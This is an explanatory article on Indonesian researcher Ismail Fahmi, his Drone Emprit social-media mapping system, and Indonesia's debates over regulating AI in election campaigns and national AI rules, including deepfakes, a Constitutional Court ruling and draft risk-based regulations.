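# Ismail Fahmi on Regulating AI and Online Platforms in Indonesia

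## Who Ismail Fahmi is and how he studies online debate

Ismail Fahmi is an Indonesian information scientist and the founder of Drone Emprit, a system that collects social media posts and news articles and maps which accounts spread which messages. Indonesian journalists quote him on disinformation, election campaigning and AI policy. He contributes to debates about regulation as someone with long experience tracking how political messages spread on Indonesian social media, not as a lawyer or an official, so it matters what such tracking can establish.

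Fahmi has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Institute of Technology Bandung and a master's and a doctorate in information science from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, according to *Ismail Fahmi*, his speaker biography for the French conference Les Rencontres Économiques. His research interests include natural language processing (getting computers to analyse ordinary text), social network analysis and plagiarism detection. He teaches at Universitas Islam Indonesia (UII) in Yogyakarta.

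He also runs a company, PT Media Kernels Indonesia, which sells the system under the names Media Kernels and Drone Emprit. Legowo's 2023 case study, *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru* ("When the Spread of Fake News Gives Birth to a New Industry"), gives the fullest account of the business. Work on the software began in Amsterdam in 2009, and it came into use in Indonesia in 2012. Fahmi's public role came later. In *Beating the buzzers*, the anthropologist Yatun Sastramidjaja dates the launch of Drone Emprit to the online attacks on Jakarta's then governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, before the city's 2017 election.

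Together with UII, Fahmi set up Drone Emprit Academic, which gives students, researchers and journalists free access to social media data. By Legowo's count, it had hosted 1,088 studies, of which 109 were still running. Most people know his work from his personal Twitter account, which had about 125,000 followers in 2022. Drone Emprit's official account had 2,709 at the time and had been inactive since 2019. By June 2022, Fahmi had also put 305 slide decks online for anyone to download.

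Fahmi mentions a few Indonesian institutions whenever he talks about rules. The Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo), since renamed the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), oversees the internet and publishes lists of false stories. Its *Laporan Isu Hoaks* (2025), for example, lists as a hoax a video about President Prabowo handing out 40 million rupiah in aid. (The ministry has had a secretary general named Ismail, who is a different man.) The General Elections Commission (KPU) runs elections, and a separate body, Bawaslu, supervises them. The main law on online conduct and speech is the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, or ITE Law.

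### How Drone Emprit works

An analysis starts with keywords. Fahmi told Suhenda (2022), in *Experts question politicians' 'big data' claims on term extension*, that researchers usually begin by writing algorithms that select only the social media posts relevant to their topic. Databoks reported that Drone Emprit searched in February 2024 for "JIS" and "GBK", the initials of two Jakarta stadiums where rival presidential tickets were campaigning. It gathered four days of material from Twitter, Instagram, YouTube and online news. Because the keywords determined what was collected, the data left out people who supported a candidate online that week without naming a stadium.

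Each tweet comes with a date, an account name, a follower count, a profile photo and the number of retweets and likes. Fahmi uses social network analysis to turn this data into a graph of the links between accounts. Each account is a point, and a line joins two points when one account shares or answers the other's post. Accounts with many incoming lines are the ones whose messages spread.

People mostly share posts they agree with, so their accounts form clusters. Clustering software looks for groups of accounts with many more links among themselves than they would have if the same number of links were placed at random. On a contested issue, the picture often shows a dense cluster on each side and a few scattered accounts between them. The software can't identify what each cluster stands for, so an analyst has to read the posts and label them. An angry reply links two accounts just as a friendly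 one does, which is one reason to look at tone as well as volume. In 2018 Drone Emprit was already scoring politicians on both, and Fahmi told The Jakarta Post (2018) that "popularity does not always reflect favorability".

The last step is to look for signs of coordination. An analyst checks who posted first, how fast the message spread, whether many accounts posted the same words at the same time, and whether those accounts had any earlier connection with the cause.

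In September 2019, for example, students were organising protests under the hashtag #GejayanMemanggil ("Gejayan is calling", after a street in Yogyakarta). Then a second hashtag, #TurunkanJokowi, took off, demanding the removal of President Joko Widodo (Jokowi). When people asked Fahmi who was behind it, he compared the two patterns and found that #TurunkanJokowi began to trend a day after the students' hashtag, that the accounts pushing it were outside the students' network, and that student accounts had neither written nor amplified it. He concluded that it was not one of the students' demands and warned that outside messages might also appear at the marches.

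Legowo later traced #TurunkanJokowi to a tweet from March 2018, so nobody had invented it for the protest, but the surge in its use was new. A surge from outside the student network is consistent with a planned hijacking, and equally consistent with ordinary opponents of the president joining a protest that had suddenly become popular. The map helps separate the two crowds, but it doesn't show whether the people outside the student network were paid or sincere.

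The method works best for establishing the order of events, because such claims are easy to check against time stamps. In August 2025, after protesters in Jakarta demanded the dissolution of the House of Representatives (DPR), Drone Emprit examined posts from 10 to 26 August. Nugroho (2025) reported in *'Drone Emprit' links negative coverage of parliament to DPR dismissal narrative* that the idea had been circulating well before the demonstration of 25 August, and that Fahmi said it tends to return whenever there is bad news about parliament.

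Insani (2020) reached a similar view of the tool's purpose in *Pemanfaatan Drone Emprit untuk Penguatan Ketahanan Siber dalam Pemetaan Hoaks*, a master's thesis on hoaxes in the 2019 presidential campaign. Insani compared Drone Emprit with a standard American cybersecurity framework, which also covers protection, response and recovery, and found that it helped identify and detect hoaxes. Its usefulness depended on how quickly the people responsible and the authorities then cleared the matter up.

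### What the maps leave out

Network graphs don't show funding, and the best evidence for this is a project Fahmi took part in. *The threat of cyber troops*, a 2021 article he wrote with Sastramidjaja, Berenschot and one other author, describes how a research team used Drone Emprit's software to map several political controversies. With the maps as a guide, the team traced and interviewed 78 influencers and "buzzers", the Indonesian word for people, often paid and anonymous, who push political messages online. Its information about funding came from the interviews, and the article reports only "indications" that politicians, circles around ministers and businessmen had paid.

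A graph also doesn't record what readers came to believe. The same article calls the effect of such campaigns on public opinion "notoriously difficult" to assess, although its authors suspect it was considerable. They point mostly to timing. A poll taken at the height of one online campaign showed majority support for its goal, and protests against a labour law died down after another, but both could have happened for other reasons.

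Legowo notes that fact-checkers can't easily reach closed networks such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A rumour that spreads through family chat groups may leave hardly any trace in Drone Emprit's data, so little activity on its maps is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

Access to even the public part depends on what companies are willing to share. Twitter was for years the most open of the large platforms, and researchers relied on its API, which lets outside software collect posts in bulk. In 2023 the company shut off the free academic version. Oxford Internet Institute researchers, who had used it to study voter suppression, called the decision disappointing, and The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described scholars struggling to replace the tool. Drone Emprit was still collecting tweets in February 2024, so it kept some form of access.

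### The claim of 110 million

The 2022 dispute over public support for postponing Indonesia's next election best shows both the strength and the limits of Fahmi's method. In March of that year, several parties in the governing coalition wanted to postpone the 2024 vote, which would have kept Jokowi in office longer. Luhut Pandjaitan, the coordinating minister for maritime affairs and investment, said on Deddy Corbuzier's podcast that "big data" from 110 million social media users showed most Indonesians in favour. Suhenda (2022) reported in *Politicians, experts question Luhut's claims on longer term for Jokowi* that he didn't say how or when the data was collected, or who processed it. A few days later he refused to publish it, according to Detik's *Minister Luhut won't reveal big data supporting election postponement to public* (2022).

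Fahmi responded on Twitter on 12 March, and CNN Indonesia's *Analysts debunk claim 110 million people support election postponement* (2022) reports his calculation. Only 10,852 of Indonesia's roughly 18 million Twitter accounts had taken part, directly or indirectly, in discussion of a third term for the president, and most of those rejected the idea. Fahmi rounded the number down to 10,000, or 0.055 percent of Twitter users. Applying that share to the country's 140 million Facebook users gave him about 77,000 people. He said somebody would have had to inflate the data by 1,000 times or more to reach 110 million.

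The arithmetic is correct: dividing 110 million by 77,000 gives a factor of about 1,400, and using the unrounded figure of 10,852 accounts still gives about 1,300. The step from Twitter to Facebook is shakier because Fahmi had no count for Facebook. He assumed that people there talk about politics no more than people on Twitter, whom he called the fussiest about political issues. That assumption may be wrong, but it would have to be wildly wrong for the minister to be right, because 110 million is nearly four in five of all Indonesian Facebook users, and they would all have had to be discussing one constitutional question.

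The source of the 10,852 figure is less clear. According to CNN Indonesia, Fahmi was quoting Lab45, an Indonesian research group. VOI's *Public Demands Data Sources, Luhut Refuses To Be Transparent, Rocky Gerung* quotes a tweet in which he credits a figure of about 10,000 to Drone Emprit's data. Both may be true if Lab45 used Drone Emprit's software, but neither outlet reported that. The topic also shifts slightly, because a third term and a postponed election are different proposals, and a search for one will miss some of the discussion of the other. This hardly matters when the gap is three orders of magnitude, but it could decide the result in a closer case.

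Fahmi counted people who talked about a postponement, but Luhut claimed to know what people wanted, and someone can favour a postponement without posting about it. Fahmi therefore showed that the minister's number could not have come from the source he gave, but left open what Indonesians thought. Polls answered that question. A survey of 1,000 people by the newspaper Kompas, which Suhenda cites, found 62 percent for holding the vote on schedule and 10 percent for a delay of two or three years. The polling firm SMRC also found 10 percent for a delay, and, as Djawanews reported, about 85 percent of social media users wanted the election on time. This last figure is the strongest evidence against Luhut's claim, because the claim was about social media users.

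### Clients and independence

Fahmi contradicted a senior minister in public while his company was selling its services to government. Legowo says Media Kernels has more than 70 clients and markets to government, business, non-profit organisations and education. Some of these clients may well be the kind of organisation whose online campaigns Drone Emprit could expose. Fahmi partly concedes the problem in his motto for the system: "We don't claim to be neutral, but we insist on being truthful."

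He still has a good reputation. The Rest of World profile *How one coder became Indonesia's misinformation guru* reports that the great majority of observers think he successfully manages the line between possible clients and possible targets. Sastramidjaja, who has published with him and so isn't impartial, calls his work important and points to the free services he gives civil society groups, academics and schools.

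Twitter users are harsher. In April 2022 Fahmi published an analysis that attributed a new wave of #TurunkanJokowi posts to people taking advantage of a student demonstration. Most of the replies that Legowo looked at disputed the finding. One user suggested that, to be fair, he should also examine who was backing a third term or a delayed election. Fahmi had challenged the minister's numbers for that cause a month earlier, but he had counted the participants without saying who was driving them. In December 2021 another user asked where his data came from and sneered that anyone could buy his product. Fahmi replied with a video of a talk in which he explains the technology, which addressed the method but not the jibe about money.

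Partisans also use his credibility. In September 2021, accounts praised Drone Emprit's "digital electability" figures as very accurate and added the name of Puan Maharani, a leading politician. Fahmi can't prevent this, though Legowo thinks he makes misreadings more likely by simplifying his results for Twitter.

Fahmi's published record counts in his favour. His findings have embarrassed the government in some cases and its opponents in others, he posts his slides publicly, and outside researchers can run their own searches on Drone Emprit Academic. He could still be biased in what he chooses to study. Testing for that would require knowing which clients were paying at the time of each analysis and which analyses he never posted. He also has a commercial interest in regulation, because his company sells social media monitoring to public bodies and stands to gain or lose from how the state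 polices online content.

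## Rules for AI in election campaigns

In June 2023, eight months before Indonesia's general election, the KPU announced that AI was outside its remit. Suhenda (2023) reported in *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies* that, according to the commission, campaigns could use AI as long as they broke no existing law. Deepfakes (images, videos or sound recordings made or altered by AI to appear to show a real person) were already common on Indonesian social media. Many were harmless, such as the clips of Jokowi singing popular songs that had drawn millions of views, but observers worried about what would come next.

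### Fahmi's case for a regulator

Fahmi took a different view five weeks later, on 21 July 2023, at a webinar run by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. The wording below is the institute's, from its summary of the event (ISEAS, 2023), which may omit some steps of his reasoning.

Fahmi argued that AI systems learn from the data people give them, which is often biased, and that people can use the biased results to push a particular view of a presidential candidate. Even someone with a poor understanding of AI can use the tools to produce fake images, comments and chatbot dialogues, and the likely result is an overwhelming amount of low-quality political content. The fake dialogues also give a false impression of public engagement. All this raises the risk of misinformation and can distort how voters see the candidates. Fahmi concluded that national and global bodies should regulate AI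 in every area, including election campaigns.

Fahmi thought candidates could use AI in positive ways during campaigns, to generate content, post more often and reach more people. Asked about TikTok, which had helped attract young voters in Malaysia's recent election, he thought Indonesian candidates would very probably use it too. He added that its use needed to be regulated and that the information posted there had to be credible.

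The premise about biased data is less relevant to campaign rules than the others, because a photograph can be forged without biased training data. Bias matters more when a voter asks a chatbot which candidate is better, and the remedy for that would apply to the companies that build chatbots, not to campaigns. The premises about cheap fakes and simulated engagement are stronger. They extend a problem Fahmi had tracked for years, since buzzers were faking popular enthusiasm by hand long before they had chatbots. The premise about the effect on voters is the weakest. The summary gives no evidence for it, and the 2021 article on cyber troops that Fahmi co-wrote had called such effects very hard to assess.

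The uses he accepted are in some tension with the harms he feared, because both involve AI increasing the volume of political messages. They differ in whether voters can tell who is speaking and whether the content is real. A rule based on that distinction would target disguise, for example by requiring labels on AI-made content, and could leave most other campaign uses of AI alone.

Even if all the harms are real, they justify a new Indonesian regulator only if existing law doesn't cover them or existing agencies can't enforce it. The KPU assumed that existing law was enough, and the ISEAS summary doesn't include a response from Fahmi on this point or describe what powers his regulator would have. The case for a global body is clearer, because participants also discussed foreign states using AI to influence the election, and an Indonesian agency has little power over people abroad, though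 no such body could have been running by the February 2024 election.

The other speaker, Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati of Perludem, an Indonesian association for elections and democracy, proposed steps that could begin sooner. She wanted more transparency about how campaigns use social media, and she wanted civil society groups, government and platforms to work together to detect and expose disinformation. She also proposed warning voters about false stories before they see them ("pre-debunking"), because official corrections in the 2019 election had failed once a hoax was on social media.

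Pre-debunking needs no new law, and nearly seven months was enough time to try it. It would work better against familiar kinds of hoax than against an unforeseen forgery. Transparency is harder to get without legal force, because a campaign with something to hide won't disclose it voluntarily. Agustyati worried about the lack of rules on disinformation, so she wasn't siding with the KPU. Her proposals still challenge Fahmi's conclusion, since he would need to explain why a regulator should come before, or in addition to, measures like these.

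### AI in the 2024 election

Three tickets ran in Indonesia's presidential election on 14 February 2024. Anies Baswedan's rejected generative AI as a political stance, Ganjar Pranowo's used chatbots, and Prabowo Subianto's, which won, used AI-made images.

Hadi and Gandryani (2025), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu* ("The Urgency of Regulating the Use of AI in the Election Law"), describe how Prabowo's campaign used image generators such as Midjourney to turn a stern former general into a "gemoy" (cute and adorable) cartoon, which appeared on billboards across the country, then on shirts and stickers. The two legal scholars argue that this imagery made the campaign more effective and contributed to his victory. They cite about 19 billion TikTok views for the hashtag #Prabowo, but that figure is not enough to support the claim. It amounts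 to more than 90 views for each of the 204.8 million registered voters, and it includes videos with the hashtag that didn't show the cartoon.

Deepfakes appeared as well. Erwin Aksa, a Golkar politician, posted a video on his social media account in which the dead former president Suharto urged people to vote for Golkar. Another video showed Jokowi giving a speech in fluent Mandarin, a language he doesn't speak. Hadi and Gandryani point out that he had long been rumoured to be an agent of China, so anyone who thought the video was real would have taken it as confirmation. Yuniar A. reports in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes* that people also misused the likenesses of Anies and the party leader Surya Paloh.

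The ministry, then still called Kominfo, counted 3,235 election-related hoaxes on social media and search engines from 17 July 2023, and 1,971 of them (about 61 percent) were removed. The total doesn't measure AI's role in the election, because it doesn't separate deepfakes from old photographs with false captions or from invented text. The ministry would have struggled to separate them reliably, since by its own account it had no specific technology for identifying deepfakes.

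The removal rate is similarly limited because it doesn't measure how many people saw a hoax before it came down. A single item that reached millions could matter more than a thousand that hardly anyone opened. Hadi and Gandryani note that removals and official corrections take time and sometimes depend on reports from the public, while a deepfake spreads quickly. Even good figures on audience size wouldn't establish whether anybody voted differently. The 2024 election confirms Fahmi's prediction that people would use AI for both ordinary campaigning and forgery, but it remains unclear how much difference either made.

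### The Constitutional Court on altered portraits

The first binding rule on AI in campaigns came from the Constitutional Court. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer who brought the case as a voter, had asked the court to review several articles of the 2017 Election Law. One of them defines campaigning as an effort to persuade voters by offering a vision, a mission, a programme or the candidate's "self-image". He argued that nothing stopped candidates from passing off heavily manipulated pictures and voices as authentic.

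The Court partly agreed on 2 January 2025, in ruling 166/PUU-XXI/2023. It found the phrase "self-image" conditionally unconstitutional, which means the phrase stays in force only if officials read it in a particular way. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), "self-image", where it concerns photos and images, must now mean original and recent pictures of the candidate that nobody has "excessively edited/manipulated" with the help of AI. The judges reasoned that some candidates did display pictures that no longer matched their real appearance, which could lead people to vote against their true preferences. They linked the rule to the constitution's guarantee of honest elections and to the citizen's right to information.

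Gugum had also asked for the rule to cover voices, and for campaign material to be free of digital manipulation or at least to carry a readable notice of it. The Court answered that adding these requirements would mean writing a new norm, and that lawmakers could consider them when they revised the Election Law.

Kunto Adi Wibowo, a political communication scholar at Padjadjaran University, welcomed the ruling. In Antara's *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI* ("Expert considers Constitutional Court ruling on AI campaign ban important"), he predicted that Indonesians would probably no longer see AI "gemoy" figures. He said studies show that voters with little commitment to politics often choose candidates by their faces, which makes falsified faces dangerous.

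Fahmi's prediction about the cartoon may be too confident. He is right on a literal reading, since a cartoon isn't an original, recent picture. But the Court's reasoning is about voters receiving false information, and few people would mistake a big-eyed cartoon for a photograph. The KPU or a later court could decide either way.

There is no readily available comment by Fahmi on the KPU's campaign rules or on this ruling, so his view of them is unknown.

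### A retouched portrait and a forged speech

Two cases show how far the law now reaches. In the first, a candidate uses AI to look 15 years younger on her campaign poster. The ruling plainly applies, and she is easy to identify because her name is on the poster. But the Court's summary sets no threshold for "excessively", so officials would have to decide, for example, whether a candidate may remove a blemish but not a double chin. The wording also singles out AI, although a skilled person could produce the same face with ordinary photo software. The requirement that the picture be "original" might cover such edits, but Gugum had asked for a rule on digital manipulation in general and didn't get one. The verdict also contains no penalty. These gaps are fairly small, and the KPU could close most of them with a technical guideline and a check on candidates' photos, so this case gives no reason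 to set up a new regulator.

The second case is a forged recording in which a candidate appears to insult a religious group, posted by an anonymous account three days before the vote. The ruling is of little use here because it covers how candidates portray themselves, not fakes made by their opponents, and it doesn't cover voices.

The rest of the Election Law doesn't help much. Article 280 forbids insults, incitement and threats in campaigns, but Hadi and Gandryani find nothing in it on disinformation, AI or deepfakes. It also binds only campaign organisers, election participants and their teams. Volunteers who never registered with a campaign fall outside it, and the official team can deny responsibility for them, which leaves Bawaslu unable to act. The KPU's campaign regulations required each participant to register its social media accounts and allowed at most 20 per platform. These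 rules restrain only official accounts, but the flood of content Fahmi described could come from anyone.

The KPU was right that other laws apply. In Rumah Pemilu's *Special Regulations on AI in Elections Need to Be Set* (2025), Alifian Arrazi of the Center for Digital Society said that prosecutors can use the ITE Law against AI-made disinformation and hate speech. But he found the existing norms ambiguous and wanted election participants to label AI-made content. The 2023 circular on AI ethics doesn't cover elections. Prosecution also tends to come too late. Yuniar A. writes that the authorities can't prosecute a hoax until someone reports an offence or a loss, and by then the polls may have closed.

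Requiring a label wouldn't stop the forger either, because someone who hides his name won't add one. The requirement would suit the Suharto video much better, because Erwin Aksa posted it openly. For the forged recording, the hard parts are finding out who made it and responding within hours. Fahmi's proposal is strongest here, if his regulator had the staff and legal powers to do both. An existing agency with the same powers might do just as well.

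### Plans for the 2029 election

Bawaslu wants to be that agency. In September 2026 its commissioner Lolly Suhenty said that regulation had to come first and that she hoped it would give Bawaslu clearer authority to supervise the use of AI. Habibie (2026), in *Jurus Bawaslu Hadapi Ancaman Deepfake Pemilu 2029*, reports that Bawaslu had meanwhile begun teaching its staff what AI is and how it works. Utama (2026), in *RUU Pemilu Belum Dibahas, KPU Fokus Benahi Manajerial Teknis Penyelenggaraan*, reports that in July the KPU was also waiting for lawmakers to decide on the revision of the Election Law and was working on the technical management of elections.

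Hadi and Gandryani had called for that revision in 2025, together with a general law on AI, and said the KPU and Bawaslu could then base technical rules on both. Remotivi's *Menata Ulang Regulasi Kampanye Politik di Era Digital* (2025) ("Reordering the Regulation of Political Campaigns in the Digital Era") similarly concluded, after group discussions that included both election bodies, that reform of political campaigning had to begin with the legal framework. This differs from the KPU's attitude in 2023, although taking part in the discussions doesn't prove that the commission changed its mind.

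On 5 October 2026 a working committee of the DPR, Indonesia's parliament, agreed on ten issues for the election bill. Republika's *Panja RUU Pemilu Soroti Intervensi AI dalam Pemilu* (2026) reports that information technology and AI are among them. Al Fiqri's *Panja Tetapkan 10 Isu Strategis RUU Pemilu, Ditargetkan Rampung Desember* (2026) lists the item as the "application of digital systems", which could just as well mean electronic vote counting as deepfakes. Neither description commits lawmakers to labels, a rule on voices or new powers for Bawaslu.

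Press reports disagree about what the committee meant to finish in December 2026. Al Fiqri reported that it hoped the bill would pass by then. On the same day, Anugrahadi (2026), in *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI*, reported that the end of December was the deadline only for a draft and the academic paper behind it. Anugrahadi's account looks more likely, because three weeks later Utama (2026), in *Komisi II DPR*, also reported a year-end target for a draft, with the revision to be finished by March 2027 at the latest.

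On 30 November 2026, Bawaslu's chair, Rahmat Bagja, said that the use of AI still had no rules, which is nearly true apart from the ruling on portraits. He wants the rules written first and then a plan for handling violations, with that work done in 2027. Habibie (2026), in *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*, also describes Bawaslu's new index of election risks, which adds measures of disinformation, hate speech and the supervisors' own readiness to respond. In 2026, Fahmi made a case for national AI rules that went well beyond elections.

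## From voluntary AI ethics to binding national rules

Indonesia's closest equivalent to general rules for AI is a circular letter on ethics, which the communications minister signed on 19 December 2023, eight weeks before the general election. Two presidential regulations are supposed to follow, and Fahmi's fullest remarks on AI policy are about these planned regulations.

### The 2023 circular

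The 2023 circular addresses companies whose business is AI-based programming, along with public and private "electronic system operators", the Indonesian legal term for those who run websites, apps and other online services. Kominfo Next's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an issue of the ministry's magazine, describes the audience more loosely as organisations and companies that use AI, but neither description covers individual buzzers.

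InfoKomputer, which printed the contents, lists nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development, and intellectual property. Some are too general to guide anyone, such as inclusivity, which means paying attention to equality, justice and peace. The values on personal data and intellectual property mostly refer companies to existing law.

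The practical part is more specific. Companies should protect the public when they use data, prevent racism, plan for risks and crises, and share information about how they develop their systems so that others can avoid harm. They should also make sure that AI doesn't set policy or make decisions on matters that concern humanity, a strong demand if taken literally. The wording on transparency is weaker, because companies "can" tell entitled users how they handle data.

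The circular has no penalty of its own because it is only guidance. Budi Arie Setiadi, the minister who issued it, said that violations would be handled under existing laws such as the ITE Law and the Personal Data Protection Law, according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. A company that misuses customer data can therefore be punished, as it could have been without the circular, but a company that violates only the circular's ethical values cannot.

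Budi Arie defended the circular as a "bridge" to a fuller law. He said a binding law needed parliament, which was about to face an election. VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* reports that his deputy, Nezar Patria, called the circular "soft regulation" that could become the basis for stronger rules. Wahyudi Djafar, who then headed the human rights group ELSAM, also saw merit in starting with ethics and moving on in stages. This defence was reasonable in December 2023 but has weakened since, because the binding rules still haven't arrived.

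Fahmi's view of the circular is unknown, and he doesn't mention it in his reported remarks of January 2026.

### What Fahmi said in January 2026

Those remarks come from *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026), an English report by the state radio broadcaster RRI, which credits the news agency Antara for the quotations. RRI quotes only two short passages and paraphrases most of his argument, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

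At the time, Komdigi was preparing one presidential regulation on AI ethics and another on a national roadmap for developing AI. Fahmi supported the effort. "Regulation" can mean ethical guidance, binding duties or coordination within the government, and his argument is stronger for some of these than for others. People are free to ignore ethical guidance, such as the 2023 circular. An authority can enforce a binding duty, for example by fining a company that skips a required safety check. Coordination means settling which ministry writes which rule and whether the rules fit together.

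Fahmi began by saying that people shouldn't see regulation as restricting AI, because it gives direction while the technology spreads quickly. That is true of guidance and coordination, but a binding duty restricts whoever must follow it. His claim is more defensible if it means that rules can forbid a few uses and make the others easier, because businesses then know what is allowed. Mohammad Ridwan Effendi of the Bandung Institute of Technology made roughly this argument in the same report when he said that legal boundaries would encourage innovation. The argument is plausible, but neither man is reported as offering evidence for it.

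He then listed the risks of having no shared framework: biased algorithms, disinformation, misuse of data and unequal access for the public, and a lack of legal clarity for innovators. These problems need different remedies. Indonesia already has a data protection law, so preventing misuse of data is partly a matter of enforcing it. Disinformation often comes from anonymous accounts that no corporate ethics rule will reach. Fixing unequal access depends more on spending than on rules, and Fahmi also urged investment in skills, AI literacy and "social readiness".

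The strongest case for new rules is legal clarity. Effendi said existing law places responsibility on people and institutions, which leaves gaps when an AI system makes a decision with social or economic consequences. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that one company built on another's model, and the system misses a tumour, somebody is responsible, but the patient may not be able to find out who. Effendi wanted it to be clear who must answer for such harm.

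Nezar Patria raised a similar problem in August 2026, when he asked how to hold AI accountable once it "starts taking action" by itself. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, reports that the planned rules would require human oversight and algorithms that auditors can check. These requirements would help the patient gather evidence but wouldn't settle whether the hospital, the seller or the model's developer should pay.

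Fahmi also argued that national rules should coordinate the ministries, respect data protection and Indonesian cultural values, and support digital sovereignty. He added that they should not require the same paperwork from everyone.

### A shopping chatbot and a public aid system

The last of these points is a version of risk-based regulation, in which duties grow with the harm a use of AI could cause. Fahmi welcomed the government's plan to regulate this way and warned that uniform requirements for ethical reporting and risk assessment could hold back startups and local innovators. His own company gives him a stake in this, but the argument is common, and Nezar later said much the same about "one-size-fits-all" rules.

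A draft of the ethics regulation dated 27 January 2026, about two weeks after Fahmi's remarks, sets out three risk classes, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Unacceptable risk covers uses that threaten users' safety and human rights, such as real-time face recognition in public places without a legal basis. High risk covers systems that use sensitive personal data, including health, biometric and financial data, or that could significantly affect areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential public services. Low risk covers systems that pose little or no threat to rights or public safety.

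Two invented cases show how this would work. In the first, a clothing shop in Bandung with five employees puts a chatbot on its website to suggest shirts and answer questions about delivery. The draft's examples of low risk include product recommendations and chatbots that give general information, so the shop's chatbot belongs in the lowest class. The shop still has to handle customers' data lawfully and shouldn't mislead them. A long risk report would take the owner several days and protect hardly anyone, since the worst likely outcome is that a customer buys a shirt they don't like.

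If the shop then lets customers pay in instalments and has the chatbot decide who qualifies, the system uses personal financial data and affects access to credit. That moves it into the high-risk class, even though the shop still has five employees. Here Fahmi's concern for startups conflicts with his support for risk-based rules. If duties depend on risk, a small firm with a high-risk product has to do the paperwork. The state could still help with free templates or advice, but it shouldn't waive the assessment just because the firm is small.

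In the second invented case, a ministry uses AI to decide which poor households receive cash. Noer and Putra write in *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026) that the government plans to use AI to determine who is eligible for cash transfers. They point to Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system averaged people's incomes and sent false debt notices to welfare recipients with irregular working hours. The same error could happen in Indonesia. A farmhand who earns 6 million rupiah in each of two harvest months and nothing in the other ten has an average income of 1 million a month. A system that used only the average would count him as having income in the months when he earned nothing.

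This system is high risk under almost any interpretation, because it uses financial data and controls an essential public service. Under the plans Nezar described, its developers would have to assess the risks from the design stage, tell people that they are dealing with AI, and build in meaningful human oversight. To help the farmhand, that oversight would have to include an official who can see why the system refused him, has the authority to overrule it, and has enough time to consider his case.

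### Who decides what is high risk

The public aid system also shows why it matters who classifies AI systems. One of the draft's examples of unacceptable risk is public social scoring that combines sensitive personal data to determine access to services. A system that combines households' financial data to rank them for aid comes close to that description. Its defenders would say that a means test isn't a social score, and they would probably be right, but someone still has to decide how to classify it. If it is classed as an unacceptable risk, the ministry presumably shouldn't run it at all, rather than running it with safeguards.

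The draft would leave much of the checking to those with an interest in the result. Mondaq reports that AI businesses would assess their own systems, while ministries and other institutions would monitor their sectors and handle complaints. The ministry that hands out aid could end up supervising its own software. The draft exempts non-commercial research and strategic and sensitive uses in defence and security from monitoring, although state surveillance is one of the areas where mistakes can do the most damage.

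Noer and Putra defend the reliance on self-assessment, arguing that Indonesia's regulators are still building the capacity to supervise AI and could not enforce a strict system. That is a good reason not to inspect every shopping chatbot, but a weaker one for letting the operator of a public aid system assess it, because there will be few such systems and an outside auditor could examine each one.

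Specialists had similar doubts early in the year. Kuniawan (2026) reports in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that experts broadly welcomed the ethics regulation but warned of unclear definitions of risk, overlapping requirements and uncertainty about who had the authority to enforce it. In his reported remarks, Fahmi doesn't say who should classify a system or hear an appeal. The regulatory bodies he called for in 2023 could do both, but in January 2026 he spoke of coordination.

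### Coordination without money or powers

Fahmi wanted regulation to serve as a "national coordination umbrella", in RRI's paraphrase, and the government has adopted the same image. Antara (2026) reports that in June 2026 Komdigi's minister, Meutya Hafid, said the ministry would provide only a broad umbrella regulation and each sector could write its own rules under it. She named ten priority sectors, including food security and the creative industries.

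The draft roadmap regulation assigns coordination to a task force under the Komdigi minister. The lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that it would monitor the roadmap, align technical standards and prevent ministries from issuing overlapping rules. Dave Laksono, a Golkar politician and deputy chair of the parliamentary committee on communications, criticised this plan at a hearing with experts on 25 May 2026. According to parliament's news service (DPR RI, 2026), he echoed an expert's remark that the task force was "too advisory" and added that having one minister coordinate so many ministries looked difficult from the start.

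A presidential regulation formally binds ministries because ministers answer to the president, but disagreements between ministries are hard to resolve. If the health ministry and Komdigi want different rules for diagnostic software, a task force that can only advise has to persuade the health minister or take the dispute to the president. The president can settle a few such disputes, but probably not dozens a year.

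Noer and Putra attribute the drafts' delay partly to long talks between ministries, and say that some provisions cover areas that other ministries traditionally regulate. This supports Fahmi's view that Indonesia needs coordination, but also suggests that issuing a rule won't be enough to achieve it.

Laksono also complained that the roadmap was too "normative" and its funding unclear. The published plans partly support his complaint about funding. Universitas Gadjah Mada describes an earlier white paper that made the state budget the main source, whereas Fitrianggraeni and Putri's account of the draft regulation emphasises public-private partnerships, a "Sovereign AI Fund" and private investors. Both accounts concern money for developing AI, but auditors and complaint handlers also need salaries, which investors have little reason to pay.

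### Digital sovereignty and cultural values

"AI regulation is an instrument of digital sovereignty, not just technical rules," Fahmi said. Digital sovereignty means a country's ability to control the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on. Rules can help, but they can't supply computers or engineers. According to Antara, Nezar has made the same point, listing research, computing power and skilled people alongside regulation. Laksono complained that the roadmap didn't explain concretely how Indonesia would reduce its dependence on foreign AI. He asked whether it would make the country a player in AI or merely an orderly user of other people's.

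Onno Purbo, another Indonesian technology expert quoted by RRI, offered the most practical answer. He wanted the rules to require open standards, data portability and interoperability (the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together). If the aid ministry can export its records in a standard format, it can leave a supplier that raises its prices. If it can't, the supplier holds most of the power even if Indonesian law governs the contract. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) similarly describes sovereignty as a capacity that a country has to build.

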